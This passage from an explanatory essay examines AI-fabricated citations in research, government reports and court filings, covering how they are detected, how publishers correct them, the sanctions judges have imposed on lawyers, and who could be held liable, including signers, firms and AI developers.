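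ChatGPT can also leave a tag in a web address that names the chatbot as the source of the link. Bienz and colleagues found one in a conference paper whose authors had declared AI use only for grammar. A search of Google Scholar returned nearly 17,000 articles with such links. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of similar traces. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*, the list includes codes that ChatGPT has left in place of its search citations since February 2025. Some authors have pasted in the chatbot's own remarks. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed 500 examples, found mainly through such remarks.

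These traces are good evidence that somebody used a chatbot, but not that the text is wrong. The tagged reference in the conference paper was real. Someone who follows a link from ChatGPT, reads the article and cites it properly may copy the tag with the address.

Text with no trace of AI may still have come from AI, because many AI answers never contain a trace and ordinary editing removes the rest. On 29 May 2025, the day the faulty references became news, the White House updated its report and removed several of the "oaicite" markers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts scrutinize ‘MAHA’ report’s AI use*. Anyone who opened only the new version would have seen fewer signs of AI than the reporters did. Some people also remove the signs on purpose. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found evidence that authors try to conceal their use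 of AI.

Habits of style are even less dependable. A researcher named Reinhart found that some of the patterns he identified in older versions of ChatGPT had shrunk or disappeared in newer ones, according to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*. Wiki Education still uses Pangram, but only to choose which text needs a closer look, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). A false alarm then means some extra reading and perhaps an awkward email.

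### After the error is out

Once a document is public, its publisher can correct or withdraw it, tell the people who relied on it, and tell the people it falsely cited. In most of the cases so far, the responsible organisation did no more than correct or withdraw the document.

*Disability Studies Quarterly* did more in March 2026. Two weeks after an issue came out, a reader wrote to say that an article cited them for work they hadn't written. According to *Editors' Introduction* (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026), the editors confirmed the error, checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false citations. At five minutes per footnote, that check would take nearly ten hours. The editors retracted the article and wrote to the scholars it had falsely cited.

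One of the six was Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard. She told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that the editor had handled the matter in an "exceptionally thoughtful and caring manner", and that she suspected most invented citations are never discovered. Telling these scholars can also help catch errors, because they know their own publications and can recognise the same invented citation when it turns up elsewhere, as Ben Williamson did.

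Other journals have been much slower. A paper in a Springer Nature pharmacy journal in November 2025 credited a cofounder of Retraction Watch with an article in *Nature* that doesn't exist. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had not corrected the citation, even though it named someone who investigates bad papers for a living. Topaz likewise found that journals had left nearly all the medical papers he flagged uncorrected.

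A correction can also hide the problem it fixes. According to PolitiFact, the new version of the *Make America Healthy Again* report replaced the fake citations with sources that supported its findings, and in places changed how it presented those findings. The document improved, but a clean new file doesn't show people who had already used the first version which claims had lost their evidence. A dated list of changes on the same page would show them.

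Reaching the people who relied on the original is the hardest part, because the publisher seldom knows who they are, though it usually knows the next organisation in the chain. A journal can look up later papers that cite the article, a consultancy can write to its client, and a hospital can contact the surgery that received a patient's summary. If each recipient passes the warning on, it can follow the same route as the error. It still won't reach someone who copied a paragraph without citing it.

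### What a saved draft would add

The editors of *Disability Studies Quarterly* could also tell when the false citations got in, because they had kept the article's earlier versions. All of them appeared after the first round of peer review, so those reviewers hadn't missed them. The author then confirmed using AI to generate a list of references to strengthen the article's citations.

Without a record, an investigation can fail to explain how an error got in. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal in November 2026. The editors had been unable to explain how several fake references got into it.

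Drafts can show when a reference was added, but saved chats would show what the writer asked for and everything else the model supplied in the same answer. An investigator would then know which other references to distrust. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the original chats could have led the lawyers to the errors they left in their second brief.

Comparing drafts before publication can also prevent errors. Software can list every reference that changed during an AI edit. For Maxim Topaz's manuscript, that list might have had one entry.

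Keeping everything also carries risks. Prompts may contain a client's secrets or a patient's history, and a lawyer may worry that the other side will demand to see them. California's rule that police must keep the first AI draft of a report avoids some of these problems, because the department already holds the recording the draft is based on. A sensible minimum for most offices would be to keep both the chat that supplied the sources and the last version before each AI edit for as long as they keep the document.

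### Who checks, and who pays

Checking takes the least total time at the start of the chain. A writer can check a report's 20 references in 100 minutes. If 200 readers each checked them, it would take 333 hours, most of it spent repeating the same work.

The software is also more useful to the writer. If a writer ran the checker from the earlier example on references fresh from a chatbot, 10 per cent of them invented, about two in three of its alarms would be correct, instead of one in 14, because many more of the references are invented. The writer also knows what each source was supposed to show.

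A program can also repair entries at this stage. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the titles and author names of 931 real papers and asked for full references. Of the entries, 50.9 per cent were correct in every detail. When the models revised their entries against official records, the share rose to 78.3 per cent. Accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones, even with search.

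Writers can save time by skipping the check, so a publisher may have to do it instead. A single check by the publisher protects every reader. *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (Nature, 2026) describes an analysis by Nature's news team and Grounded AI, one of the companies that now sell publishers tools for this. The analysis suggests that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 probably contain invalid AI-generated references. Grounded AI stands to gain from a high estimate, but the large audits are consistent with it.

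Publishers can also shift part of the checking work to the writer. *Disability Studies Quarterly* now requires a DOI link for every citation that has one, so that a copyeditor can test it with a click. In the conference papers that Bienz and colleagues examined, the vast majority of references had no DOI.

When nobody has checked a reference earlier, the burden falls on readers. A hospital librarian told Retraction Watch that fake references in reputable journals were a problem for the searches she does to inform patient care. In court, opponents, clerks and judges have to do the checking, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free national database, so a tribunal there could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search", but an American without a lawyer often has no equivalent.

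Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could run an automatic check when a document arrives, or even before. The court would pay once, and the filer could fix a mistake before the judge or the other side spent time on it. But the check would also raise false alarms. In their test, GPT-5 flagged a quarter of the 132 genuine citations that a search of the free database didn't find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A clerk who gets an alarm should ask the filer for a copy of the case before anyone mentions a penalty.

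## Who answers for the error?

If a clerk finds that a cited case doesn't exist, the court has to decide whom to hold responsible. Judges nearly always choose the person who signed the document, wherever the text came from.

### What a signature promises

In American federal trial courts, this responsibility comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs and files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support in existing law or argue seriously for changing it. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers invented cases whether they came from a chatbot, a clerk or a client, because a reasonable inquiry would reveal that they don't exist.

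Rule 11 limits the penalty to what will deter a repeat. A judge who acts without a request from the other side can fine the lawyer, but can't use the rule to make them pay the opponent's fees. For larger awards, judges often turn to a court's *inherent powers*, its authority to protect its proceedings without relying on a written rule. The Supreme Court upheld an order for nearly $1 million in fees on this basis in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the real decision to which a plaintiff later attributed an invented sentence. Judges must generally find bad faith to use inherent powers, which is one reason they look so closely at what lawyers say after somebody questions a citation.

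In England, the leading ruling is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister hired by a law centre to act for a homeless man cited five cases that don't exist. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, the law centre dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI. The High Court thought that either she had included fake cases deliberately or her denial was untrue, and that either would be contempt of court. It did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and her supervision was in question. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators, and cleared the paralegal who had sent the reply on the solicitor's instructions.

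In the second case, a client claiming £89.4 million did his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor put it into a witness statement. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the case. The High Court accepted that the solicitor hadn't known the cases were invented, since nobody trying to deceive the judge would have cited a fake decision of her own, but it referred him to his regulator too.

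Under *Ayinde*, lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else who has, must check the results against an authoritative source. Carelessness alone isn't contempt, which requires knowing that the material is false or having no honest belief that it's true. But the High Court said that public criticism alone will rarely be a sufficient response. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to make sure everyone there understands these duties, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

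### From a warning to $110,000

American penalties vary widely. The examples in the table come from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, which covers 19 selected matters, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

| Case | What the court ordered | What the lawyers had done |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | $110,204 in penalties and fees; permanent dismissal of the plaintiffs' claims | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported |
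| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) | $49,500 from the law firm and $10,000 from a lawyer | Misrepresented the law 14 times in one brief |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) | $15,000 from each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees and double costs | Refused to answer the court's questions |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 from each of two lawyers and six-month suspensions | One told the judges three times that AI "was not used" |
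| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | No fine; removal of three lawyers from the case, public reprimands and referrals to the bar | Admitted using ChatGPT when the court asked |
| *United States v. Farris* (2026) | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case and possible discipline | Left staff to supervise the AI, but admitted it promptly |

One of the harshest penalties came on 31 March 2026 in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, an Alabama case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Relying on his inherent powers, Rule 11 and Alabama's rule on honesty towards courts, Judge Terry Moorer made a lawyer pay $55,597 of the other side's legal fees. He also referred the lawyer to the state bar and recommended that it find him incompetent to practise. The opponents had spent 218.9 hours dealing with the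 lawyer's misstatements of law, and the court had spent about as long. Moorer also described a badly prepared trial and years of other failings, so the referral isn't a fair guide to what fake citations alone would bring. The fees are a better guide because they cover only the time spent on the misstatements.

Most lawyers face much lighter consequences. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's list record a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction such as a suspension or a referral. Many of the other cases ended with a warning.

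Some lawyers don't pay the fines they receive. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal court fined a Cleveland lawyer $7,500 in October 2025 for citing four invented cases. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing the following March. In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely for this and other misconduct. A suspension is harder to ignore and can extend to other courts. After *Lnu*, the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) barred one of the two lawyers from the immigration courts as well.

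### Refunds, retractions and a year's ban

Outside the courts, a client, employer or publisher usually decides the consequences. Deloitte gave up the last instalment of its Australian fee, and the chief constable in Birmingham retired. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. The officer lost frontline duties. The problem was more the statement's wording, which the mother had never used, than any invented fact.

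Publishers can retract a work, which also warns later readers. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references.

In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors face a one-year ban from arXiv if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. After the ban, they can post a paper only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. In fields where researchers read new work on arXiv months before it appears in a journal, this penalty could hurt more than a $3,000 fine.

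The standard of evidence matters because an author who copied an invented reference from Google Scholar didn't necessarily fail to check a model's output.

### Can a misled reader sue?

Most of these penalties give nothing to a final reader who acted on the error. A client who paid for a faulty report can sue under the contract. A reader without a contract would usually have to claim *negligent misstatement*, which means financial loss caused by somebody's careless false statement. The law varies between countries, but such a reader generally has to show that:

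1. the statement was false and its author did not take reasonable care;
2. the author knew it would reach this reader, or a small known group, for a particular kind of decision;
3. the reader relied on it, and it was reasonable to do so;
4. this reliance caused the loss.

The second condition excludes most readers of published documents. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that auditors owed no such duty to investors who had bought shares in reliance on a company's published accounts. A business that relied on KPMG's public report about AI agents would probably lose a claim against KPMG for the same reason. A bank might win a claim against a consultant who had known that the bank would use the consultant's report to decide on a particular loan.

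A reader who could easily have checked the claim may fail the third condition. In *Steel v. NRAM* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled against a lender that had sued over a careless email from a borrower's solicitor, because the lender could have found the truth in its own files. A law firm that relied on an invented case in somebody else's memo might lose for the same reason, while a patient or a small client has a better excuse for trusting a professional. A reader fails the fourth condition if the claim was true and only its reference was fake, since the reader then lost nothing by believing it.

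In the best-known successful claim involving AI, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. But Moffatt got the false answer directly from the airline. A reader who gets an error after several people have passed it on would have to discover it and work out who introduced it before making a claim.

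Someone who loses time or money when an opposing lawyer cites invented cases usually can't sue that lawyer for negligence, because lawyers seldom owe a duty of care to an opponent. This makes fee orders like the one in *Heimkes* more important.

### When does the AI company answer?

The most-cited American ruling on an AI company's liability for false output is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from a Georgia trial court in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

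The judge ruled for OpenAI on several separate grounds. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and OpenAI's general notices said it could make mistakes, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no actual harm. The case therefore doesn't establish that a disclaimer always protects the company. If Riehl had believed the story and published it, it would have been harder to argue that a reasonable reader would not take the answer as fact, or that Walters had suffered no harm.

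The regional court in Hamburg, Germany, took a harder line that September. It issued a preliminary order against Elon Musk's company xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim on X about the funding of the campaign group Campact. Grok's post was public, so readers could see the claim without anyone passing it on.

Defamation protects the reputation of the person a false statement describes. A reader who relied on an invented source has a different complaint, that they lost money or a lawsuit because they believed it. Riehl saw the disclaimer, but a judge or client who gets the text from an intermediary doesn't. Even so, the reader has no easy claim against the developer, which didn't know they would rely on its model's answer. The developer will also argue that the intermediary, who did see the disclaimer, should have checked the answer.

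Europe's new product liability directive helps only some readers. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient physically harmed by an invented diagnosis in an AI summary might therefore have a claim against the tool's maker, but a company that made a bad investment because of an invented study would not.

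### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

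One objection is that the Air France pilots had minutes and confusing instruments, while a lawyer usually has days and can look up a citation at any time. This seems right for fabricated references. It is less convincing for an AI scribe's note, because the doctor can check the note only against their memory of one consultation among many. It is also weaker when software adds a reference without telling the author, as happened to Maxim Topaz.

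There is a good practical case for holding only the signer responsible. The reader knows who signed and doesn't have to find out which tool or assistant made the mistake. The signer also knows what the document is for and can check it before anyone relies on it. If signers could avoid responsibility by blaming a clerk or a chatbot, they would have less reason to check.

But the signer's employer often sets the deadline, chooses the software and decides whether anyone has time to check. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, another Alabama case, a judge ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library. Courts can also spare firms that take precautions. The large firm Gordon Rees voluntarily paid more than $55,000 after invented cases appeared in a bankruptcy filing, and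 ABA Journal reports that the judge reprimanded only the lawyer because the firm "took reasonable steps". Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, where the lawyer has no employer to share the blame.

The argument for holding the developer liable too is that it can fix a fault once for millions of users. Tay checked 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none were invented. Such tools can use ordinary code to compare each reference in the model's answer with the papers the search found. If a developer could easily add such a check and doesn't, it seems fair to hold it partly liable. But the check can't guarantee that a real paper supports the claim it is cited for, and a developer liable for every mistake might make its model refuse many useful questions.

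These positions can be combined. The signer could answer to the reader in every case, since the signer is the person the reader can find. The signer or their employer could then recover part of the cost from the developer if the tool introduced an error that ordinary care would have missed, or if the developer had advertised that such errors couldn't happen. Present law makes this recovery difficult, especially where the user has accepted terms that limit the developer's liability.

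### Do the penalties work?

Judges have punished lawyers more severely since 2023, yet American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, by Vaquill's count. At the pace of early October, they would reach about 465 in 2026. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* concluded in July 2025 that reprimands and modest fines were "insufficient deterrents", and noted that they have little effect when the client keeps the lawyer.

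These figures can't show that penalties fail, because the number of cases depends on several things at once:

$$\text{cases} = N \times a \times e \times d$$

N is the number of filings by lawyers, a is the share written with AI, e is the share of those that contain a false source, and d is the share of faulty filings that end up on the list. Penalties are meant to reduce e. Between 2024 and 2025 the count grew about fifteenfold. If lawyers' use of AI grew fivefold and a faulty filing became four times as likely to be noticed and listed, e would have fallen by about a quarter. The fivefold and fourfold increases are made up, but a and d very probably both rose. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and Charlotin started his list only in April 2025, so he may have missed more of the earlier cases.

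Courts also take time to punish faulty filings. The lawyer in *Heimkes* filed his brief in July 2025, more than eight months before the order, so the 2026 figures include people who hadn't yet seen the harshest penalties when they filed. The falling quarterly counts in 2026 don't prove that penalties work, since better models could also explain them.

No study seems to have properly tested whether penalties reduce invented citations. Such a test would check the citations in a random sample of filings, including those nobody had complained about. It would compare lawyers with people representing themselves in the same courts, before and after a severe penalty. Both groups can use the newer models, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If the share of filings with invented cases fell by half among lawyers and by only a tenth in the other group, penalties would plausibly explain the difference,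 though lawyers may also have bought better tools.

The available cases show only that penalties and training don't stop everyone. According to Charlotin, the court in a December 2025 Mississippi case found that the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI in five other cases, even though the lawyers had attended training.

Research on crime suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment, as Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*. The two trade off in the earlier example of the self-interested intermediary, who faces 100 minutes of checking and a 64 per cent chance of a false reference. If readers expose one faulty document in 50, checking is worthwhile for the intermediary only when the penalty is equivalent to more than 130 hours of work. If they expose one in ten, that threshold falls to about 26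 hours.

A $3,000 fine is about what the opposing lawyers in *Heimkes* charged, on average, for 12 hours of work. The fine alone would make checking worthwhile only if readers exposed more than one in five faulty documents. Embarrassment and the risk of suspension presumably deter lawyers more than the fine does.

Scientists have less to fear, because preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of invented references, as Zhao and colleagues found. A year's ban is severe enough to matter even when the chance of being caught is low, but arXiv could also raise that chance by checking every reference list when a paper is submitted. If the check caught nine in ten faulty papers, a penalty equal to three hours of the author's time would be enough, and correcting a returned paper might take about that long.
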